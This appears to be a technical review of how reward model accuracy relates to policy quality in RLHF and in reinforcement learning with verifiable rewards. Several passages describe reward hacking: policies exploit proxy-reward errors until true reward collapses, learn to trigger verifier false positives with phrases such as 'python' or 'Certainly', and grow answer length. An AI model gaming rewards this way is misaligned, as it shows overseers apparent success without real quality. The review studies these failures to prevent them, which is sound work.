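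The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so the peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every size of reward model, so only $\beta$ varied with size, and it was lower for larger models. Under best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's size.

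More preference data also raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients followed no clean pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of distinct comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't.

Gao and colleagues tracked validation loss, not pairwise accuracy. They found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss give equal true reward at best-of-1,000, whatever mix of model size and data produced that loss. If so, someone building reward models within one model family could predict a lot about true reward from one measurement of validation loss. Razin and colleagues showed that this doesn't extend to reward models trained on answers from different sources.

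### What the peak means for accuracy

As the KL penalty weakens, the idealised policy's true reward changes in proportion to the covariance between the proxy and true rewards over its current answers. This covariance is positive if the proxy orders most pairs of these answers correctly, with more weight on pairs that have wide gaps in both rewards. The covariance is zero where the true reward peaks, so accuracy on the policy's own pairs should be near 50% there, unless the correctly and incorrectly ordered pairs have very different gaps.

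Independent normal errors leave the covariance unchanged, so they can't produce a peak, as Gao and colleagues also point out. They attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. In one of their examples, a reward model has learned that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

### What later work confirmed and revised

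*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve of the same shape as the reinforcement learning one also fits DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues supply a theoretical reason for the early rise and fill in the missing role of data. In their model, with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain can't exceed

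$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. At first $K$ is the smaller term, so the limit rises with $\sqrt K$, as on Gao's curves. Beyond about $\log(pM)$, moving further can't raise the limit.

This suggests how far to optimise. With 100 times as many comparisons, their upper and lower bounds allow the KL divergence to grow by between 2.3 and 4.6 nats, which for best-of-n means roughly 10 to 100 times as many samples. However, their main fits test the height of the peak, not its position. The fits also can't always distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. For the smallest reward model with clean labels, the two explain 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation respectively. The experiments used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they don't show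 what happens to a policy in training.

### Reweighting the original comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues measured the fall in accuracy directly in a toy example. The policy picks a point on a square, starting from a normal distribution around the centre. The true reward is a surface with many bumps, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units, far too few to reproduce that surface. The reward model was accurate on pairs of points from the initial policy, but as the policy moved, accuracy on pairs from the current policy dropped quickly, and the true reward rose and then fell.

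Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble what the policy writes now. The weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_c)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{initial}}(y_c)\,\pi_{\text{initial}}(y_r)}$$

If one answer has become twice as likely and the other three times as likely, the pair counts six times as much. In the toy example, the reward model was retrained after every 200,000 samples. Each new reward model was more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the best possible reward in three stages, whereas with ordinary PPO it got stuck.

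They then tried the method on language models, treating the scores of an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. The table gives the share of answers that this model scored higher than reference answers.

| Task and policy | Initial policy | Ordinary training | Three stages with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia-1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
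| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia-1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The policies clearly improved, but the reweighting probably was not responsible. Weights for whole answers get extreme. If every token in two 100-token answers becomes 5% more likely, the pair's weight is about 17,000. To keep a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns 17,000 into 1.01, so they were retraining on almost the same mixture as before. Powers up to 30 times as large gave no consistent improvement.

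The method also changes the KL penalty so that after each stage it measures distance from the latest policy instead of the initial one. In a test with one random seed, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Win rates for the full method varied by about 2 points between seeds in the main experiment, so the additional 4-point gain is weak evidence that the reweighting helps. The language-model experiments measured win rates and reward scores, not ranking accuracy, so only the toy example shows accuracy recovering.

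### Accuracy during longer runs

A team that includes all three of these researchers later measured accuracy throughout training. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO, and compared the proxy's ranking of the policy's current answers with the true reward's. On the summarisation task, accuracy fell towards 50% as the KL divergence grew. The proxy reward kept rising, while the true reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then collapsed. The covariance calculation predicts this pattern. Smaller reward models lost accuracy faster.

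Ono and colleagues slowed the decline without changing the reward model. A small scoring error can reverse the policy gradient update for an answer whose score is close to its group's average. For each answer, they compute how far the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to move to push it across the average:

$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h - \bar h\rVert}$$

Here $A$ is the answer's score minus the group average, $h$ is the reward model's internal representation of the answer, and $\bar h$ is the group's average representation. They multiply each answer's update by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta$, which shrinks the updates from fragile answers and reverses those from answers with $\Delta$ below $\epsilon$.

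With this method, accuracy on the policy's own answers stayed around 60%. For Pythia-1B, the final win rate on summaries was 60.0%, compared with 21.0% for plain Dr.GRPO. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same task, the method's win rate was 66.0%, slightly below plain Dr.GRPO's 66.9%. Each method's settings were chosen by the true reward's win rate, which a developer without a stand-in can't do.

With plain training, Pythia-1B reached 62.9% in the 2025 experiment and 21.0% in this one, on the same task and with the same model serving as ground truth. The two experiments used different algorithms and settings, so how well a reward model holds up seems to depend heavily on how the policy is trained against it.

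*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a reward that the policy did not learn to inflate. The reward was a judge's probability that an answer is correct, and over 100 steps and 25,600 samples its average stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers. But 100 steps is short, and a stable average doesn't prove that the ranking was stable.

### Stopping early, penalties and retraining

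The simplest response is to stop training before the true reward falls. This needs no extra training, but the proxy reward doesn't show when to stop, so someone has to label answers from several checkpoints. With 400 independent pairs and perfect labels, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of 4.8 points. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, 60% is measured as 55%, and distinguishing it from 50% takes about four times as many pairs. Stopping early also gives up any gains a better reward model could have added. Ono and colleagues found that their method reached a higher true reward than stopping the plain run at its exact peak.

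A KL penalty slows the policy down. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on true reward as early stopping: a penalised policy did no better than an unpenalised one at the same KL divergence. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. The penalty still has to be strong enough. When Ono and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001, the true reward collapsed with or without their method. (If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, even a penalty may not help.)

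Collecting new labels on the current policy's answers addresses the cause. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained reward models on answers from the policy, a weaker model and a stronger model. All of them improved on validation data from their own source, but those trained on another model's answers did not improve results on the final tasks.

Gao and colleagues estimate what repeated relabelling could gain. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model for each, and the coefficients stay the same, their curve predicts an extra true reward of

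$$\beta\, d \log k$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $d = 4.48$, adding a second reward model halfway would raise the gain from 1.8 to 3.0. This estimate is probably optimistic. The formula must fail for large $k$, because it predicts that the gain grows without limit as retraining becomes more frequent.

Each round requires new labels, which become less reliable if the policy's answers become more alike. The policy also influences the next reward model, because that model is trained on the policy's answers. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses this feedback loop and proposes a penalty based on how sensitive the reward model's parameters are to retraining.

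Retraining on the original comparisons requires no new labels and takes little computation. In Ackermann and colleagues' Pythia-1B run, retraining twice increased the total time from 549 to 653 minutes on eight GPUs. But the developer must know how likely the initial policy was to write each training answer, and reweighting can't add information about answers that nobody has compared.

### Specifying accuracy at several distances

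A builder who wants a reward model to stay accurate throughout training should set accuracy targets at several distances from the initial policy. A specification might require 70% at the start, 65% at a KL divergence of 10 and 60% at 50, measured on the training prompts with a policy trained by PPO. The distances should depend on the intended length of training, because accuracy at distances the policy will never reach doesn't matter.

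Checking it takes a trial run:

1. Train a policy against the reward model and save checkpoints near the stated distances.
2. At each checkpoint, sample two new answers to each of several hundred held-out prompts.
3. Label the pairs with the true reward or with people, and compute the accuracy and its margin of error.
4. If a stand-in is available, also record how much the average proxy reward has risen compared with the average true reward, because accuracy misses overrating that all answers share.

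The trial policy has to train against the reward model under test, because a policy trained against a different reward model would reach the same KL divergence by exploiting different errors.

The specification should also state the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so 60% accuracy at a distance of 5 means different things for the two methods. They found the methods much more alike when they plotted true reward against proxy reward, which makes the gain in proxy reward a useful second measure of distance. For best-of-n, the builder can measure accuracy without trial training, using pairs of winners at n = 4, 16 and 64, which correspond to KL divergences of 0.6, 1.8 and 3.2.

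Experimenters also need these measurements. If two reward models start at 75% accuracy, but during training one falls to 55% and the other only to 70%, a difference between the resulting policies is weak evidence about the effect of 75% accuracy.

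## Experiments with pass-or-fail rewards that err at a set rate

Most of the policy experiments so far used a strong reward model in place of the true reward. Mathematics and programming allow a more reliable standard, because an answer key or a set of unit tests (short checks that run a program and compare its output with the expected one) can usually establish whether an answer is right. Developers train reasoning models on such checks, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The verifier, the program that does the checking, scores each answer 1 or 0. An experimenter can flip a good verifier's scores at any chosen rate, train a policy on the altered scores, and grade that policy with the original verifier. This sets the accuracy of the reward directly, without training a reward model.

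### From error rates to pairwise accuracy

A verifier's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that it passes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it passes. Their difference is known as Youden's index:

$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong answers more often than right ones.

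To convert $J$ into pairwise accuracy, take one right and one wrong answer and subtract the wrong one's reward from the right one's. The difference is 1 if the verifier orders the pair correctly, −1 if it reverses them and 0 if they tie. Its average is therefore the share of correct orders minus the share of reversed ones, and it is also TPR − FPR. If ties count as half,

$$\mathrm{acc} = \frac{1+J}{2}$$

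This conversion is new arithmetic and comes from no paper.

The tie rule strongly affects the measured accuracy. A verifier that passes 30% of right answers and no wrong ones has $J = 0.3$ and an accuracy of 65%, but 70% of its pairs are ties. If ties counted as errors, its accuracy would be 30%. The formula also leaves out pairs of two right answers or two wrong answers, which matter in training.

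### Learning above 50% and unlearning below it

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models how a noisy verifier affects a policy trained with GRPO. It sorts the policy's answers to a prompt into a few recurring types, such as different solution methods, each of them right or wrong. Like RLOO, GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of a group of answers to the same prompt, but it also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Types that score above average become more common, much as in biological models of natural selection.

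Let $p$ be the total probability of wrong answers, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards and $\eta$ the learning rate. With one right and one wrong type,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor on the right except $J$ is positive, so the policy eventually stops giving wrong answers if $J$ is positive and gives only wrong answers if $J$ is negative. At $J = 0$ the policy doesn't change on average. This threshold corresponds to 50% pairwise accuracy, so a verifier with 55% accuracy eventually trains as good a policy as a perfect verifier.

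The same holds with many types of answer, though the correct type that is most common at the start displaces the other correct types. A policy that never gives a correct answer at the start can't learn to give one.

Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps at $J = 0.5$ as with a perfect verifier. That is correct while half of the answers are wrong, but the slowdown grows as the policy improves. If both error rates are 25%, their equation predicts that learning is 3 times slower than with a perfect verifier once 10% of answers are wrong, and about 9 times slower at 1%.

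The threshold also assumes that training has no KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower $J$ leaves it closer to the starting policy. Accuracy then affects the final policy as well as the speed of training.

To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems without a KL penalty. They flipped the verdict on each answer independently, and ran every setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. After two passes over the training problems, the results were:

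| Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | $J$ | Pairwise accuracy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 45% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 65% | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 65% | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 85% | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 100% | 20.8% |

The policy goes from improving to getting worse at the threshold the model predicts. At 85% accuracy it had made 73% of the gain from training with error-free rewards, and at 65% less than half of it. The runs were too short to show whether training with noisy rewards eventually catches up with error-free training. The collapse at 45% is surprisingly complete for a verifier so close to the threshold. Rad and colleagues suspect that answers grew too long as the policy got worse. The training software gives cut-off answers a zero even if they were on the right track, which would lower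 $J$ further.

The two verifiers with 65% accuracy gave different results, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are more dangerous than false negatives. They cite their late-stage learning rates as evidence, but those rates support the opposite conclusion, because the model predicts faster progress late in training when there are no false negatives.

Their equation explains this better. When 87% of answers are wrong, a verifier that rejects most right answers gives nearly every answer a zero, so $\sigma$ is small (0.19, compared with 0.44 for the verifier that passes too many wrong answers). Dividing by the smaller $\sigma$ makes learning 2.3 times as fast. The equation assumes very large groups, and for the groups of 8 in this experiment the same calculation gives a speedup of about 25%. Once fewer than half of the answers are wrong, learning is faster with the verifier that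 passes too many wrong answers. False positives may therefore be the worse error only on problems that the policy usually gets wrong.

### Noise on whole groups and on single answers

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used a different kind of noise. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset, with 16 answers per problem in each group, and tested it on 90 others. The reward was the share of three unit tests that an answer passed. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they made a new random draw and, with a chosen probability, reversed every test result for all 16 answers at once.

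A reversed group has exactly the opposite ranking, so a noise rate of 20% gives 80% pairwise accuracy. The clean run scored 89.0% on average at two fixed points late in training. The losses compared with it were:

| Groups reversed | Pairwise accuracy | Change in score (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 90% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | 85% | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
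| 20% | 80% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 75% | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 70% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 60% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 50% | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The model scored 48.7% before training, so training with the 70%-accurate verifier still produced about 95% of the gain from clean rewards. But the intervals allow for larger losses, and they cover only variation between training runs (three to six per setting), not the uncertainty from using just 90 test problems.

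Some of the gain may also have little to do with programming. Answers without a code block received a penalty of −0.25, which the noise never changed. Early answers often reached the length limit before producing any code, so the policy learned to finish its answers even when the reward was very noisy.

Plesner and colleagues also tried graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The model scored 54.0% before training. At the best checkpoint of each training run, it scored 60.0% with clean rewards and 60.3% with rewards reversed in 30% of groups. These are single runs, so they show only that the noise did no obvious harm.

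Noise on single answers cost more. With a noise rate of 10%, the final scores were:

| What the noise reverses | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| All answers in a group | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| All tests of a single answer | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| Single test results | 85.2% | 86.4% |

The last two rows are based on one or two runs per model, so their order means little. But pairwise accuracy can't explain the pattern. When one answer passes every test and the other fails every test, accuracy is 90% whether the noise reverses whole groups or single answers. It is about 99% when the noise affects single test results, because one wrong result out of three rarely changes which answer scores higher.

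Plesner and colleagues explain why whole-group noise does so little harm. Reversing every reward in a group flips the sign of that group's update, so with 10% noise the average update is 80% of the clean one and points in the same direction. Noise on single answers scrambles the ranking within a group.

Pairs of equally good answers probably add to the difference. Late in training, many groups contain only right answers. Reversing every reward in such a group leaves the answers tied and has no effect. But if the noise reverses only one of the 16 rewards, that answer falls almost 4 standard deviations below the group average. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so training strongly discourages a correct answer. These updates cancel out on average but make training noisier, so an experimenter who sets $J$ should also report how often equally good answers get different rewards.

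### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a builder can adjust the training instead of the verifier. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. The backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

With an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 80%, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. Right answers then average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. However, the correction increases variance, which grows quickly as $J$ approaches zero.

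The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, here 20%. It multiplies the update for each passed answer by 0.2 and for each failed one by −0.8. These weights average to zero over right answers and to −0.7, which is $-J$, over wrong ones. The policy therefore learns by moving away from wrong answers, and the average update points in the same direction as it would with error-free rewards.

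Neither correction changes pairwise accuracy, because a pass still gets a higher value than a fail. Standard GRPO would cancel the backward correction completely when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so Cai and colleagues apply their corrections after that step. Applying them there also changes the size of the updates, which may account for part of the improvement.

Cai and colleagues imposed error rates of 10% and 20%, which together give 85% pairwise accuracy. Both corrections brought the policies close to those trained on clean rewards. The backward correction performed worse when they overestimated the error rates, while wrong estimates hardly affected the forward correction.

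For a more realistic test, they used a rule-based checker for maths answers, which often rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. During training, a small language model rechecked a sample of the rejected answers to estimate the false-negative rate. The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks:

| Policy | Before training | Rule checker | Language model as judge | Rule checker plus rechecks | Rechecks and forward correction |
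|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction adds 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain rule checker. With rechecking of rejected answers but no correction, three of the four policies did worse than with the rule checker alone, even though rechecking should have raised the true-positive rate. Perhaps the rechecking model also passed some wrong answers.

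In another of their experiments, uncorrected training lowered the model's score even though $J$ was positive for every answer format, which is hard to reconcile with the threshold at $J = 0$. They set the false-negative rate at 5% for some formats and 45% for others, with an FPR of 20% throughout, so pairwise accuracy was 87.5% or 67.5%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score fell from 20.3 to 17.6 with uncorrected training, but rose to 31.2 and 31.9 with the two corrections. A KL penalty can't explain a fall below the starting point.

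### Random errors and errors a policy can find

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, compare 58 studies of verifier errors, many of which seem to contradict each other. They trace most of the conflicts to differences in the kind of error. An error is random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on something else about the answer, such as its format or a keyword.

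Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though $J$ was still 0.4. Another study found losses of up to 30.7 points from random flips, but it trained for a fixed number of passes with a KL penalty and without the usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring that limit recovered about 6 points.

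Wrong answer keys do more lasting damage when the errors match the policy's own. Zhu and Kang took the wrong keys from the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. The forward correction failed on these errors even when it used the true error rates.

The worst errors are false positives that the policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks, where clean training reached 85.6%. When the verifier passed any answer containing "python", the policy ended at 0.6%. When it passed any answer starting with "Certainly", the policy plateaued at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half of the time. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger earned and how often the policy used it early in training.

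Such a verifier can look excellent before training. Suppose its only error is to pass wrong answers that contain a certain phrase, and the initial policy uses the phrase in 1% of its wrong answers. Then $J$ is 0.99 and pairwise accuracy is 99.5%. Answers with the phrase always pass, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every answer contains it, $J$ is 0 and accuracy is 50%. All rewards are then equal, so further training on them cannot correct the policy.

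Gupta and Joshi report a systematic error that inflated the training reward but left accuracy on held-out problems unchanged. Weak unit tests in MBPP passed some incorrect programs, but the policy didn't produce more of them over 800 training steps.

### What carries over to learned reward models

The finding that a reward with 70% accuracy trains almost as well as a perfect one applies when the errors are random and average out over training. A learned reward model makes the same errors on similar answers, so they don't average out, and accuracy above 50% at the start doesn't ensure that the policy will improve.

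The closest evidence comes from Plesner and colleagues, who used two language models as verifiers to predict whether code would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 70.4% and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising, as in overoptimisation. Both judges passed more than 90% of correct answers, but a larger share of the answers the smaller one passed were wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper to support the advice that avoiding false positives should come first. Plesner and colleagues draw no such conclusion, because each judge graded only its own policy's answers and there was only one run per judge.

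A builder can turn a reward model into a verifier by passing every answer above some score, and then estimate its error rates. One maths reward model in Gupta and Joshi's review, AceMath-7B-RM, passed 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, which gives $J = 0.59$ and a pairwise accuracy of 79%. Corrections based on such estimates improved maths results by up to 6.7 points. But the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, and a policy in training may produce other wrong answers that the reward model passes far more often. None of the corrections for known error rates has been tested on errors that the policy can learn to trigger.

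In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect verifier on every tenth training step meant that learning was delayed rather than stalled. Preventing collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step, and even then the policy kept using the trigger. For a reward model trained on human preferences, the equivalent would be human judgments on half of all training steps, which few developers could afford.

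## Comparisons of existing reward models with the policies they produce

Most developers choose among reward models that others built for practical use, not to reach a particular accuracy. To test how well accuracy guides that choice, researchers score a set of these models on a benchmark, optimise the same policy with each, and correlate the benchmark scores with the quality of the resulting policies. The reward models' errors are ones that occur in practice, rather than the result of added noise or flipped labels. But the models differ in many ways besides accuracy, and researchers can't tell from a correlation which difference affected the policy.

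### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic ("focus"), and questions with several right answers ("ties"). The first five use the best-of-four format, in which guessing gets 25%. *RewardBench 2* uses this format instead of pairs because it leaves more room between chance and the best models' scores. The ties domain has its own scoring, which also checks that the gap in reward between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

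To test whether benchmark scores predict how well a reward model chooses answers, the team had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model fine-tuned on example answers, write 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests of maths, coding, knowledge, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average test results of the answers they selected. If the 113 models were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.82 to 0.91, but the team trained many of them from the same few starting models and datasets, so the real uncertainty is larger.

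Factuality was the most predictive domain, and the maths domain predicted results in maths and coding well. Focus and ties were less predictive, perhaps because none of the seven tests measures those skills.

The correlation of 0.87 is probably due in part to the choice of policy, which had plenty of room to improve. The team also tried stronger policies, but more of their 16 answers were already right, so the reward models had less to choose between.

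### A plateau under PPO

The team then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 of their own reward models and averaged the results over nine standard tests. The policy scored 54.1 before training. Since the first RewardBench uses pairs, it supplies a pairwise accuracy for each model:

| Reward models | Best-of-four score | Pairwise accuracy, first RewardBench | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
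| Nine that match the policy | 49.8–68.5 | 76–86% | 59.5–60.7 |
| Flipped labels, first model | 41.4 | 68% | 56.4 |
| Flipped labels, second model | 22.1 | 54% | 54.2 |
| Flipped labels, third model | 6.1 | 22% | 38.0 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 89% | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two trained only on Skywork data | 65.8–67.1 | 87–88% | 57.0–58.5 |

The three models with flipped labels behave as one would expect from the verifier experiments. Training against the one with near-chance accuracy did not change the policy's performance, and training against the one with accuracy far below chance made it much worse.

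Accuracy had little relation to PPO results among the nine matched models. The correlation between their benchmark scores and PPO results, calculated from the published scores, is −0.26. For pairwise accuracy on the first RewardBench, it is −0.10. If errors were independent and normal, a reward model with 76% accuracy would produce about 80% of the gain of one with 86%, or roughly 5 points instead of 6.3. But the model with 76% accuracy produced the best policy, with a gain of 6.6 points.

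There was also little difference between the nine policies to predict. They lie within 1.2 points of each other, and two whose reward models have identical listed settings are 0.8 points apart, so most of the spread could be variation between runs.

Something other than the reward model may have caused the plateau, since DPO on the same preference data brought the policy to 60.3, almost the same score. The team also reported the best checkpoint over several settings, so the comparison would not show whether a policy deteriorated late in training. An average over standard tests may also miss improvements in tone or helpfulness that a person would notice.

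Best-of-16 separates the same nine reward models better than PPO does. Its results range from 48.0 to 53.8 and have a correlation of 0.72 with benchmark score. The correlation drops to 0.35 without the weakest model, which the team trained for three passes over the same data at a high learning rate. That model scored almost 6 points lower on the benchmark than one trained for a single pass over that data at the same rate. It also scored 3.5 points lower under best-of-16, but only half a point lower under PPO.

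### Matching the reward model to the policy

The reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17 raised the policy by just 0.4 points. It started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT. Both descend from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but different teams fine-tuned them. Some of the 17 share a learning rate and a single pass over the data, which allows a fairly clean comparison:

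| Reward model started from | Preference data | Best-of-four score | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (two models) | Tulu and Skywork | 72.1–72.6 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT (two models) | Tulu | 58.9–60.0 | 53.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

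Switching the starting model to Llama improved the benchmark score and the best-of-16 result but made the PPO result 3 to 6 points worse. Across all 14 reward models that scored at least 49.8, benchmark score correlated at 0.66 with best-of-16 results and at −0.72 with PPO results.

It is unclear why PPO does worse. In a separate test on 977 prompts, the team found that reward models tend to give higher scores to text from their own starting model or related models. This bias can do little harm in best-of-16, where all the answers come from Tulu. Under PPO it might pull the policy towards another model's style, but this is untested. The size of the scores could also contribute, since PPO balances them against the KL penalty. The gap remained when the team cut the penalty by a third, but that cut may have been too small to offset the difference in scale.

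The effect may not be general. Razin and colleagues found that Pythia policies gained true reward from reward models based on Llama and Gemma. However, they used RLOO instead of PPO and measured true reward instead of test results, and either difference might explain the contrast. The 17 reward models in *RewardBench 2* also all share the policy's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, so none comes from a truly different family.

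The team attributes the Skywork models' poor PPO results to a mismatch of prompts, because PPO used prompts from the Tulu data. But these models also did badly under best-of-16, which involves no policy training, so they may have learned the wrong things from their data. Among reward models started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the best one trained on Skywork data scored 93.7 on focus and 62.9 on factuality, while the best one trained on Tulu data scored 71.3 and 74.3. The Skywork model's higher average therefore came from focus, which doesn't predict best-of-16 results well, whereas factuality does.

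The team advises developers to train a new reward model with the preference data and settings of a high-scoring one, starting from a model related to the policy, rather than use the high-scoring model itself.

### Policies judged by human voters

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier comparison in which people judged the final policies. It tested nine popular reward models that scored well on the first RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. In each training pair, the chosen answer was the reward model's top-scoring one and the rejected answer was one of random rank. DPO on each reward model's pairs produced a separate policy.

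Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compared the policies by asking a question, reading answers from two unnamed models and voting for the better one. They cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. Arena scores work like chess ratings, and each has a margin of error of about 10 points. The reward models' accuracies were measured on 16,038 earlier votes on answers by other models, with ties left out.

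| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Arena score of its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| (policy before training) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
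| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

The best and worst policies are 44 points apart, which means voters would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. No minimum accuracy would have separated these four from the rest, because the OffsetBias model added 22 points at 59.1% accuracy, while Skywork's Llama model added none at 62.4%.

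Accuracy and Arena score still have a correlation of 0.71 across the nine models, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.93. Without the two Athene models, which come from a project that shares several authors with this study, the correlation is 0.28.

Frick and colleagues compared accuracy with many other measures as predictors of how well the trained policy performed. Among the measures taken on human preference data, accuracy on human votes was the best predictor. Accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones was a somewhat weaker predictor, and maths was the most informative subject. They also had each reward model rank 20 language models by the quality of their answers, but how closely that ranking matched the human one predicted almost nothing about policy performance. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with policy performance.

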